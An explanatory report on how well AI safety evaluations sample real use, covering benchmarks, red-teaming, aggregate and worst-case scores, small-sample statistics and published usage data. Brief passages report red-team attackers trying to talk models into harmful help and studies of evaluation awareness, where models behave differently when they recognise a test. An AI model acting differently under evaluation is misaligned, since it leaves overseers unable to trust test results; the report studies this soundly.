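# How well safety evaluations of AI models cover the range of real use

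## What a safety evaluation samples and what deployment contains

A safety evaluation tests how an AI model behaves when a request, or a situation that comes up during its work, could lead to harm. Developers run these tests before they release a language model, and governments, companies and academic groups run their own. People use the results to help make decisions about release, purchase and regulation. Every test uses a limited sample of requests to represent the far larger number that people will send once the model is in use.

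The best-known format is the benchmark, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares to an exam. Every model answers the same questions, and a grader marks the responses against criteria that the evaluators chose beforehand. In red-teaming, another common format, testers try to get past the model's safeguards. Both formats measure proxies for risk. For example, evaluators check whether a chatbot supplies information relevant to a biological attack, and then have to infer the risk from its answers.

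### One test from start to finish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model the company released that September, gives an ordinary example. (A system card is the report on a model's tests that its developer publishes at release.) The test starts from a list of requests that are harmful or clearly break Anthropic's usage policy. The list spans 16 policy areas, including illegal substances and targeted violence, and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The model receives each request as a single message and responds once. A grader then decides whether the response helped with the harm. In tests of this kind, the grader may be a person or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's responses.

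The last step is to count the harmless responses. Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent of the requests when Anthropic tested it with no further instructions through the API, the interface other companies use to build their products. The figure was 99.53 percent on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat site, where the model also receives standing instructions that include safety guidance.

The score depends on which requests are on the list and how they are graded. The API figure was almost two points below that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, and most of the gap came from the illegal substances area. In one case the model declined to name an injection dose but went on to describe how to make an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly, so many responses like this counted as failures even though they discouraged drug use. With fewer drug questions on the list, the gap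 would have been smaller even though the model was the same. Anthropic also gives a margin of error of ±0.73 points, which can account for chance in sampling requests similar to those on the list, but not for kinds of request the list lacks.

### Contexts, cells and traffic

The context in which a model is used consists of the language, the field (such as health, law or programming), the setting and the kind of user. The setting is either chat or agent work. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a browser, files or code. A cell is one combination of language, field, setting and kind of user. For example, Swahili health questions from teenagers in a chat app are one cell, and the same questions from Swahili-speaking nurses are another.

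None of the items behind Anthropic's 94.67 percent figure directly tests how Fable 5.1 handles the teenagers' questions, though it may handle them perfectly well. The test's seven languages do not include Swahili, and claude.ai admits only adults. The model could still reach the teenagers, because Anthropic allows business customers to serve minors if they add safeguards, and one of those customers might build a health app for East African schools.

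Coverage is how far a set of tests includes each cell, with enough items in each to draw a conclusion about it. Having enough items matters as much as including the cell. If an evaluator adds three Swahili questions from teenagers and the model handles all three safely, that is weak evidence of safety, because a model that fails half the time on such questions would still pass all three one time in eight.

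Swahili usually counts as a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text for training and testing models, even though it has many tens of millions of speakers.

The number of cells grows quickly. Fifty languages, twenty fields, two settings and four kinds of user already make 8,000 cells, and testing each with 100 items would take 800,000 items. Most of these cells would contain very little actual use, but together these small cells, known as the long tail, can account for a lot of it.

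Judging how well a test covers real use also requires knowing the traffic, meaning the conversations and agent tasks that a deployed model handles. Few people can see this traffic. Researchers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, point out that real conversations are private, so developers usually cannot share them with outside evaluators. Even a developer may study only part of its own traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data. Their analysis excluded enterprise accounts, conversations with file attachments and all API traffic, which would include conversations in a school health app built on the API.

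### Two jobs for one test

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI observe that safety evaluations generally serve two intertwined goals. One is stress-testing, which checks whether anyone can make the model fail, including in situations that hardly ever arise. The other is estimating prevalence, the share of conversations in which a given misbehavior occurs. These goals call for different samples, and an evaluator can get a good result on one while knowing almost nothing about the other.

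In a stress test from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), automated attackers try to talk the model into harmful assistance over several messages, adjusting their approach as they go. OpenAI limits the number of attempts, and the model passes only if it resists every one. If a model gives way in 1 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will pass about 90 percent of the time when attackers get ten attempts but only about 37 percent of the time when they get a hundred. Requiring the model to resist every attempt suits stress-testing, since a determined attacker needs to succeed only once, but the result is close to useless as a guide to what happens to ordinary users.

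OpenAI's tests with hard prompts use examples from production data, but OpenAI built the set around cases in which its existing models were not yet responding well. It calls the tests "deliberately created to be difficult" and warns that their error rates do not represent average traffic. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its tests for users under 18. Those tests are evidence that Astra handles difficult conversations with teenagers better than its predecessor did in all six categories tested, but they do not measure how often teenagers get bad responses in ordinary use.

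A model's failure rate on hard prompts doesn't show how often it will fail in deployment. Suppose, for illustration, that a model fails on 10 percent of a set of hard prompts. If one conversation in 1,000 is as hard as those prompts, these conversations produce 10 failures per 100,000 conversations. If only one in 10,000 is that hard, they produce 1. A failure rate of one in 10,000 among ordinary conversations would add roughly another 10 per 100,000, and the hard set includes none of these conversations. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 benchmarks, most of which rely on pass/fail rates. When they combined failure rates with estimates of how often the risky situation arises, systems with similar scores could differ tenfold in implied risk. They recommend that evaluators use the term "observed frequency"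 instead of "probability".

Williams and colleagues give three reasons why traditional tests predict real use badly. The tests may be too narrow to include all the uses that could set off misbehavior. Their prompts are a deliberately skewed sample of possible inputs. And models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently, which is known as evaluation awareness. The researchers also checked how well results on hard prompts predicted changes in real use. They looked at kinds of disallowed content whose frequency in real use had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one GPT-5-series model to the next. The results correctly predicted whether the frequency rose or fell in 54 percent of cases, barely better than chance. That figure is rough, because the comparison covers only nine kinds of content and a few releases.

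Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models in long agent tasks where the model runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable situations in real use, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model behaves better when it notices a test. Telling the agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for did make a difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. If the gap depends on what a model takes the test to be about, a correction worked out on one test may well be wrong for the next.

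Prevalence estimates can also miss rare events. OpenAI says its method of replaying real conversations with a new model cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure at that rate would still occur about 5,000 times in a billion messages, and someone can deliberately create the rare situation that triggers it, so stress tests are still necessary. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) distinguishes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring of training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, which serves as the stress test.

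### What thin coverage does to each

A stress test finds failures only in the kinds of use the testers try. If they all write in English as adults, they will miss a weakness that appears only in Swahili or only when the user is fifteen, however much they test.

Evaluators can't know how well a model's safeguards work in a language without testing it in that language, because the common expectation that safeguards are weakest in low-resource languages does not always hold. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026) compared 61 model configurations in ten languages, using 1.9 million responses. Twenty-two of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in the low-resource languages. Testing those 22 only in low-resource languages would have underestimated their vulnerability.

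When an evaluation estimates prevalence, a cell with no items contributes nothing to the estimate, so applying the result to all use assumes that the missing cell resembles the rest. Sampling in proportion to traffic only partly helps. If the Swahili-speaking teenagers send one conversation in 10,000, a representative sample of 10,000 conversations will contain about one of theirs. That sample could give a decent estimate of how often the model fails overall and still leave their cell almost untested.

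### The case for evaluation grounded in deployment

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument that tests should start from real use. Weidinger and colleagues first point out that researchers developed fixed benchmarks to compare methods, but people now rely on them when releasing, marketing, buying and making policy about models. They argue that benchmarks, leaderboards and audits together cannot give assurances about how a system performs in different domains or for different groups of users.

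Older industries have also had to deal with gaps between testing and real use. Drug makers test in stages before patients are exposed, and aircraft makers run simulations before anyone flies. In medicine, monitoring continues after release because some side effects appear only in use, often in groups that the trials barely included. For example, reports to the American vaccine database VAERS helped reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Males aged 12 to 17 were the most affected group, and the finding led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for them. Monitoring can also improve later tests. When a database of medical device failures showed that some were linked to race, the findings informed new guidelines on who should be represented in device trials.

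The definition of safety also changes over time. Car regulators focused first on bad drivers, then on protecting the people inside the car, and later, in Europe, on protecting pedestrians and cyclists. Weidinger and colleagues want AI evaluation to develop the same way, with tests before release, monitoring afterwards, and regular revision of the tests based on the monitoring results.

This is an argument from analogy, with no experiment behind it. Its proponents acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because a drug comes with an approved use, while developers often build generative AI to be open-ended, which leaves no short list of intended uses to sample from. Broad testing is also expensive. One run of HELM, a broad suite of tests from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialized chips for the open ones.

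Since nobody can test everything, Weidinger and colleagues suggest starting with the most vulnerable groups or with high-stakes contexts such as medicine, law, education and finance. They acknowledge that this is a value judgment. They also hope that safety work in those contexts will make systems better for everyone, but this is much less certain. Researchers would have to measure, for example, whether careful testing of English medical questions helps a teenager asking in Swahili. That teenager's case would rank near the top by their criteria, but probably near the bottom by share of traffic.

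To settle the matter for this one cell, an evaluator would need to know whether any existing test includes it, how much of real use it makes up, and whether the overall score would change if the model did badly there. If the score would not change, the evaluator would also need to know what way of choosing test items would reveal the failure at a price someone is willing to pay.

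## How an average score hides a thinly tested context

Evaluators commonly report an aggregate score averaged over all test items, so the effect of a bad result in one cell depends largely on how many items come from that cell. A cell with five of 1,000 items determines half a percent of the score, even if a tenth of all conversations belong to that cell.

### Two averages of the same failure rates

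Suppose an evaluator divides all uses of a model into cells and numbers them. For cell *k*, let $r_k$ be the model's failure rate, $v_k$ the cell's share of the test items and $w_k$ its share of traffic. Apart from chance, the failure rate in the test is

$$T = \sum_k v_k r_k$$

and the failure rate in use is

$$U = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

Both are weighted averages of the same failure rates, and only the weights differ. Subtracting one from the other gives

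$$U - T = \sum_k (w_k - v_k)\, r_k$$

The gap is zero if every cell's share of the items matches its share of traffic. It is also zero if the model fails equally often in every cell, because each set of shares adds up to 1 and both averages equal that common rate. Otherwise, the two averages match only if the errors from giving some cells too much weight and others too little happen to cancel out.

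An average score understates how often a model fails in real use when the contexts with too few test items are also the ones where the model fails most. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to expect this pattern. It observes that multilingual red-teaming mostly covers languages that developers also used in the later stages of training. Languages that got less safety training therefore tend to get less testing too.

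An invented example shows how large the gap can be. A test has 1,000 items, with 950 in English and five in each of ten other languages. The model fails on 1 percent of English requests, 2 percent in nine of the other languages and 40 percent in the tenth. English makes up half the traffic, each of the nine languages 4.5 percent, and the tenth 9.5 percent.

| | Items | Share of items | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Points added to test result | Points added to rate in use |
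|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 950 | 95% | 50% | 1% | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Nine languages together | 45 | 4.5% | 40.5% | 2% | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Tenth language | 5 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 40% | 0.20 | 3.80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | | 1.24% | 5.11% |

The failure rate is about 1.2 percent in the test and about 5.1 percent in use, roughly four times as high. About three quarters of the failures in use happen in the tenth language.

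If the developer fixes the problem, so that the model fails on 2 percent of requests in the tenth language as it does in the other nine, the failure rate in use drops from 5.1 to 1.5 percent, but the expected test result only drops from 1.24 to 1.05 percent. That change is too small to detect in the score, because chance alone can move a result like this by about 0.7 points in either direction. If the model instead failed on every request in the tenth language, the expected result would still be only 1.54 percent, because a cell can't move the aggregate score by more than its share of the test items.

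The margin of error doesn't reveal a thinly tested context, because it covers only the chance variation in drawing similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second figure needs wider error bars, and some pairs of models differ significantly only on the first. But if the benchmark is 95 percent English, the population of similar questions is presumably mostly English too, so wider error bars around 1.2 percent would still be centered on the wrong number.

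The formulas also assume that the items in each cell are about as hard as the requests people really send there, which is not true in a stress test.

### What five items can show

An evaluator who suspects a problem can look at the tenth language separately, but five items provide little evidence. A model that fails 40 percent of the time in that language would still pass all five with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent.

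Medical researchers have the same problem when they try a new treatment on a handful of patients and nobody is harmed. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the highest failure rate that is still compatible with such a result. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the upper limit at 95 percent confidence:

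$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Five passes out of five rule out only failure rates above roughly 45 percent. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from small samples that a treatment is harmless. In one of their examples, a cancer drug causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31 percent of patients, and researchers want to know whether an added therapy lowers that rate. If seven patients receive the therapy and none loses hearing, the researchers can say with 90 percent confidence only that the rate is below 31 percent.

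When *n* is larger than about 30, the limit is close to 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. With no failures, the limit is about 10 percent for 30 items and about 1 percent for 300. For five items the rule would give 60 percent, so the exact formula is better there. In drug safety, regulators expect companies to apply the rule when a side effect never appeared in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the rule also works for subgroups such as age groups, where *n* is the number of people in the subgroup. Similarly, 950 English items do not lower the limit for the tenth language unless the evaluator has a separate reason to think the model behaves similarly in both languages.

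A model that passes five out of five tests might have a failure rate anywhere from zero to 45 percent. The 45 percent is an upper limit, not an estimate of the failure rate.

The usual formula for error bars is misleading in this situation. It relies on the central limit theorem, or CLT, and calculates the standard error as the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the observed failure rate and *n* is the number of items. With no observed failures, the standard error is zero, so the formula gives a failure rate of 0 percent with no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried several methods on 80,000 simulated test results with known true rates. Even with 100 items, the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. They recommend other methods for small samples, such as the Wilson interval. They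 also recommend treating each part of a large benchmark separately, because the benchmark's overall size is a poor guide to how precise the result for one part is.

Better confidence intervals show the uncertainty more accurately, but they don't add information. If the model fails two of five tests in the tenth language, the most likely result when the true failure rate is 40 percent, the Wilson interval runs from about 12 to 77 percent.

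Nobody can test every cell this thoroughly. With 20 languages, 20 fields, five settings (such as text chat, voice chat, and agents that use a browser, files or code) and five user groups, there are 10,000 cells. A test with 1,000 items would leave at least 9,000 of them empty. Showing that every cell's failure rate is below 1 percent would take about 300 items per cell without a single failure, or three million items. Even then, some cells could pass by luck. If every cell really had a failure rate of 1 percent, about 490 of the 10,000 would still have no failures in 300 items. Evaluators can merge cells so that each has more items, but a merged cell's average can hide a bad result in the same way.

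### How changing the weights can change the ranking

People often use aggregate scores to decide which of two models is safer. If one model is better in every cell, it comes out ahead however the cells are weighted. If each model is better in at least one cell, which one comes out ahead depends on the weights.

Results for older models illustrate this. For *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) assembled 2,800 prompts covering 14 kinds of safety problem, had professional translators correct machine translations of them, and gave them to four models in ten languages. A version of ChatGPT graded most of the responses after they were machine-translated into English, and human annotators found 88.5 percent of a sample of its grades correct. Yong and colleagues reanalyzed these results as harmlessness scores, where 100 means that every response was safe. They also reported each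 model's worst-case score, which is its score in the language where it did worst.

| Model | Average | Worst case | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.56 | 62.6 | Bengali |
| PaLM-2 | 82.17 | 70.1 | Japanese |
| Llama-2 | 77.53 | 63.5 | Hindi |
| Vicuna | 69.32 | 18.4 | Bengali |

ChatGPT had the best average score, but PaLM-2, a Google model, did best when each model was judged by its worst language. Vicuna, an open model, scored 94.0 in English and 18.4 in Bengali. Yong and colleagues argue that an average of 69.32 could give developers a false sense of safety and lead them to release the model in languages where it produces harmful content.

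The averages give all ten languages equal weight, which is itself a choice. PaLM-2 was safer than ChatGPT in only two of them, Hindi and Bengali, but its lead in Bengali was large. PaLM-2 therefore has the safer average once Bengali gets more than about 26 percent of the weight, with the rest split equally among the other nine languages. Bengali would easily exceed that share of conversations on a chat service in Bangladesh.

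The ranking of Llama-2 and Vicuna depends on which languages are averaged. Wang and colleagues did not score Llama-2 in Arabic or Bengali, which it didn't support, so its average covers eight languages and Vicuna's covers ten. On the eight languages they share, Vicuna averages 78.9 and Llama-2 averages 77.5, which reverses their order in the table.

The best current models, by contrast, score about equally well across languages. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated another early multilingual test with 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages was at most one percentage point. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect safety scores of 1.00 both in English and across four languages. When a model scores equally well in every context, its average is the same however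 the contexts are weighted.

Other models in the same benchmark still change places when more languages are included. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 on the English prompts and GPT-4o scored 0.56, but across all four languages Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.53 and GPT-4o scored 0.57. Equal results across languages on one set of prompts also don't guarantee equal results on another. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) used prompts written around particular countries, and attacks on ten frontier models succeeded on average 34.5 percent of the time in English, 43.9 percent in German and 48.3 percent in Spanish. These figures can't separate the effect of the language from that of the country, but neither German nor Spanish is a low-resource language.

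The weight given to each kind of harm can also change how models rank. Yu and colleagues combined published refusal rates for 20 models with the frequency of risky requests in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Averaged equally over four kinds of harm, Claude 3 Opus refused 85.1 percent of the harmful requests and the smaller Llama 3 8B refused 82.9 percent. The order reverses when each result is weighted by its share of traffic. Claude 3 Opus is then expected to fail on about 2.0 percent of requests, and Llama 3 8B on about 1.4 percent. This happens because sexual content was by far the most common of the four in WildChat, and Claude 3 Opus refused it less often. Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat is not a representative sample, so the reversal is only an illustration and does not show which model is safer.

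Rankings on capability benchmarks are just as sensitive to how the scores are weighted. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined a leaderboard that ranked 4,576 models by their average score on six benchmarks. They tried 10,000 random sets of weights. The top model changed in 38 percent of cases, and 23 different models reached first place. When they kept the weights close to equal, the top model still changed in 12 percent of cases.

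Two of the six benchmarks ranked the models almost identically, so the leaderboard in effect counted one ability twice. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) describe this as a general problem with equal weighting, because repeated or closely related benchmarks gain influence as their number grows. An evaluator who adds three more English tests to a safety suite gives English more weight in the average, probably without intending to.

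### Reporting the worst case

Yong and colleagues recommend reporting the worst-case score alongside the average, to check that a model meets a basic safety threshold in every language. This check would have caught Vicuna's failures in Bengali. It works well when each context has many test items, as in that study, which had 2,800 per language.

When each context has only a few test items, the worst-case score is mostly noise. If the tenth language in the earlier example were as safe as the other nine, the true failure rate would be 2 percent in all ten. With five items per language, there would still be a 64 percent chance of a failure in at least one language. One failure in five is 20 percent, so the worst language's measured failure rate would usually be at least ten times the true rate. With 100 items per language, it would most often be 4 or 5 percent, which is still at least double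 the true rate.

This happens because the worst of many results tends to reflect bad luck as well as bad performance. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same effect in common measures of how much a model's accuracy differs between groups, including the gap between the best and worst group. They simulated 5,000 people split evenly into groups, with the number of groups ranging from five to 150. Every measure overstated the differences, even when the model was equally accurate for all groups, and the error grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore look less fair across languages than across age groups simply because there are more languages.

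Lum and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts the variation that chance would produce. They tried it on a model that predicts income from US census records. Before the correction, the model appeared clearly worse at identifying high earners in some racial and age groups than in others, but afterward they could no longer rule out equal performance across the groups. The correction estimates how much the groups vary overall, but doesn't identify which groups the model serves badly. Dropping the small groups would also reduce the noise, but Lum and colleagues point out that this could further marginalize already marginalized people.

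Scores that give bad results extra weight, rather than counting only the worst one, have a milder form of the problem. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark that measures how much coding agents speed up software, combines results from 498 tasks into a score that gives more weight to the smallest improvements. According to *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026), the ten worst tasks carried between 58.5 and 82.8 percent of the weight in each submission's score, and a single task carried a third of the weight in Claude Opus 4.5's.

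A worst-case score also doesn't reflect how many people are affected. For example, one model might have a 40 percent failure rate in its worst cell, which receives 100 of every million conversations, while another has a 30 percent failure rate in its worst cell, which receives 100,000. The first model has the lower worst-case score, but its worst cell produces 40 failures per million conversations, while the second model's produces 30,000.

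An evaluator can improve a model's worst-case score by testing fewer contexts. Llama-2's worst score of 63.5 is slightly better than ChatGPT's 62.6, but ChatGPT's was in Bengali, where Llama-2 has no score. In the eight languages where both models have scores, ChatGPT's worst was 79.0.

### Choosing between the average, the worst case and the full table

The average is the right figure for estimating how many failures to expect, provided the weights match the traffic. It is also the most precise of the three because it uses every item. But good results for a large group can offset bad results for a small one. If most users write in English and the failure rate there is 1 percent, the average can be low even when the model often gives dangerous answers in Bengali.

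Usage weighting fixes only part of this problem. In the example with ten languages, an evaluator could reweight the existing results to match the traffic, and the score would on average be the correct 5.1 percent. But each of the five items in the tenth language would then count for 1.9 percent of the total instead of 0.1 percent, so the margin of error would grow from about 0.7 to about 4.4 points. To reduce it, the evaluator would need more items from that language. Usage weighting also treats all failures as equally bad. A failure on a request about self-harm could lead to a death, but such requests made up only 0.05 percent of the WildChat traffic that Yu and colleagues used, so they hardly affect a usage-weighted score.

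Reporting the lowest score across contexts makes more sense than reporting the average when the aim is to guarantee everyone a minimum level of safety, as in deciding whether to offer a model in a new language. The number of people who speak the language doesn't matter for that decision, but each context needs enough test items that a low score is unlikely to be due to chance.

A full table of results by cell lets readers choose their own weights. A hospital in Dhaka and a software company in Texas could each calculate the average that fits their own users. If the table also gives the number of test items in each cell, readers can see when a perfect score rests on only five items and which cells have none. But people can't easily make sense of a table with hundreds of rows, let alone 10,000. Lum and colleagues note that even three models are hard to compare by eye when there are many groups.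 Some rows will look alarming by chance, and a developer can pick a flattering one to advertise.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes publishing the usual mean together with a measure of the weakest areas, such as the worst tenth, and a usage-weighted score for a few typical kinds of deployment. One area scoring low by chance affects the worst tenth less than it would affect a measure based only on the single worst area, though each area still needs a reasonable number of test items. The usage-weighted score requires a record of who uses the models and for what, which no test can supply.

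## Usage records: who uses the models, in which languages and for what

OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish statistics on how people use ChatGPT and Claude, and volunteers have contributed several million real conversations to public collections. These records describe languages, topics and age groups fairly well separately, but much less well in combination.

### How the companies study private conversations

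In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) traced the growth of ChatGPT's consumer version from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted it. They randomly sampled 1.58 million messages from conversations held between May 2024 and July 2025, according to the summary *What ChatGPT Users Want*. All the messages came from logged-in adults on consumer plans.

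OpenAI has continued this work in a series called Signals. The latest update, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes the procedure. OpenAI first draws a random sample of 100,000 messages from each month. A language model removes personal details, and OpenAI separates each message from the user's account. Another model then labels the message by topic, by whether it relates to work, and by whether the user wants information, wants something done or is just expressing a view. The model can use up to ten earlier messages as context, but no researcher reads any of them.

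OpenAI adds a little random noise to the totals before publishing them. This technique, called differential privacy, makes it hard to learn anything about a particular message from the published figures. The company also withholds figures for small groups, according to its first report on Signals (OpenAI, 2026).

Because nobody reads the messages, OpenAI could not check their labels directly. It tested its labeling models on WildChat, the public collection of chatbot conversations, by comparing the models' labels with human judgments. The labels could be less accurate on current private conversations, which may differ from the older public ones.

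Anthropic built Clio for a similar purpose but designed it to find categories in the conversations, whereas OpenAI's labels come from a list that researchers wrote in advance. A Claude model first summarizes each conversation on a few points, such as what the user wanted. Clio then groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group, leaving out private details. Clio also arranges the groups under broader headings and drops those with too few users. Analysts see only the groups. In Anthropic's early results, which the software developer Simon Willison reported, the largest group was web and mobile app development, with 10.4 percent of use.

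Clio can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for, which could help safety evaluators. Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and in spring 2026 let three outside research institutions design and run their own studies with it.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular report on usage, sorts conversations into the work tasks listed in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalog of occupations. For the March edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled 1 million conversations from Claude.ai and its API between February 5 and 12.

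### What people use the models for

Most ChatGPT use is unrelated to work. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of non-work messages grew from 53 percent to more than 70 percent, and Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) notes that the work share continued to fall through December 2025. According to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, 29 percent of messages in June 2025 were for practical guidance, 24 percent for seeking information, 24 percent for writing and only 4.2 percent for programming.

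Claude's users do far more programming than ChatGPT's. Tasks from computing and mathematical occupations, which are mostly coding, made up 35 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic define their categories differently, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, an evaluator who weighted coding by its share of Claude.ai conversations when estimating failures on ChatGPT would give it roughly eight times too much weight.

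OpenAI's published topics are also too broad for many safety questions. According to OpenAI's guide to the February 2026 tables, "practical guidance" combines questions about health, fitness and beauty with tutoring and how-to advice. "Self-expression" combines greetings with games, role-play and conversations about relationships. A usage weight for the whole topic would treat a greeting the same as a message from someone distressed about a relationship.

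Uses that make up a small share of the total can still involve many people. According to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*, games and role-play, which include conversations where users treat the chatbot as a companion, made up only 0.4 percent of ChatGPT use. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is about 10 million daily.

The mix of uses also changes with the day of the week and the time of year. For the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) switched from sampling single weeks to sampling every day. Personal use made up around 35 percent of conversations on weekdays and just under 50 percent on weekends, when people asked more medical questions and sought more emotional support. Just before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Some changes between earlier editions may therefore reflect which week Anthropic sampled.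 For example, coursework fell from 19 percent of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12 percent in February 2026, partly because students in some countries were on winter break.

The shares also depend on whether researchers count conversations or messages. Chatterji and colleagues sampled conversations and picked one message from each, but OpenAI now samples messages directly and says the change has shifted some of the reported shares. Suppose 90 people each send two messages in a single conversation, and ten people each send fifty. The ten long conversations are 10 percent of all conversations but contain 74 percent of the messages. If people tend to have long conversations about personal problems and short ones about recipes, personal problems will have a much larger share of messages than of conversations. An evaluator who wants to know the share of conversations in which a model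 misbehaves should use weights based on the number of conversations.

### Languages, countries and ages

By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users mainly wrote in a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). The most common of these languages were Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in seven languages, which did not include Spanish or Portuguese, though Claude's users may write in a different mix of languages.

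These figures are shares of users, and OpenAI assigns each user to the language in which they send the most messages. Someone who writes 60 percent of their messages in English and 40 percent in Swahili counts as an English user. The share of messages in each language could therefore be quite different.

ChatGPT use is growing quickly in some languages that have few users. Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of ChatGPT users between July 2023 and June 2026. Relative growth in the number of users was also fastest in Africa and Asia and in less developed countries. An evaluation that weighted languages by their share of users in 2023 would already be out of date.

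Claude's use is spread unevenly across countries. In the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) listed the United States, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and South Korea as the countries that used Claude most. Adjusted for population, the 20 countries with the heaviest use accounted for 48 percent of the total in February 2026, up from 45 percent three months earlier.

Users aged 18 to 25 sent 46 percent of ChatGPT messages from people who gave their age, according to Chatterji and colleagues, quoted in *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025). OpenAI (2026) found that people under 35 still sent most messages in the first quarter of 2026. But OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share from people over 35 is rising in nearly every country, and that in France and Czechia it rose by more than 10 percentage points in a year.

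The two companies' users may also differ in gender. People with typically female first names now account for most ChatGPT use among those whose names OpenAI can classify. In Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users, women made up 12 percent of the roughly 9,700 respondents whose answers Anthropic linked to their usage. The survey was voluntary and left out infrequent users, so the true share of women could be higher.

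### Chat and agent work

In mid-2025, most use of Claude was conversation. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sessions increasingly consist of long agent tasks in products such as Claude Code, its coding agent, and Cowork, which handles other kinds of computer work. One Anthropic study analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Even a sample that large doesn't show how much of all AI use is agent work, because it covers only Claude Code.

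Chat and agent work are hard to compare partly because they don't share a natural unit. When people write a blog post with Claude in chat or Cowork, the median conversation has 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, the median session that produces a blog post has one human prompt. Counting human messages would therefore make the chat look 13 times as large as the agent session, even if both produced the same post.

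Counting requests to the model can overstate how much of its use comes from coding agents. Claude Code splits a coding job into many smaller API calls, and the Economic Index labels these as separate tasks. An afternoon of work with an agent can therefore add many records to the API data, while a long chat adds one conversation to the Claude.ai data. Combining the two datasets without adjustment would give the agent too much weight as a share of jobs, though perhaps not as a share of the actions that could go wrong.

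The table brings together the main shares for the four parts of a context. A dash marks a missing share.

| | ChatGPT, individual accounts | Claude.ai | Claude API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | More than half of users mainly write in a language other than English (June 2026) | — | — |
| Field | Practical guidance 29%, information 24%, writing 24%, programming 4.2% (June 2025) | Computing and mathematics 35% (Feb. 2026) | Computing and mathematics 46%, office and administrative support 13% (Nov. 2025) |
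| Setting: chat or agent | — | — | — |
| Users: adults by age | Ages 18 to 25 sent 46% of messages, among users who gave an age (2025 study) | — | — |
| Users: under 18 | — | — | — |

### How much use lies in the tail

Use looks more concentrated when it is sorted into broader categories. Three topics account for nearly 80 percent of ChatGPT conversations, but each covers a wide variety of requests. Anthropic divides Claude.ai use into more than 3,000 work tasks. In November 2025 the ten most common tasks made up 24 percent of conversations, and fixing software errors alone made up 6 percent. By February 2026 the top ten's share had fallen to 19 percent. API use is more concentrated, with the top ten tasks making up 33 percent.

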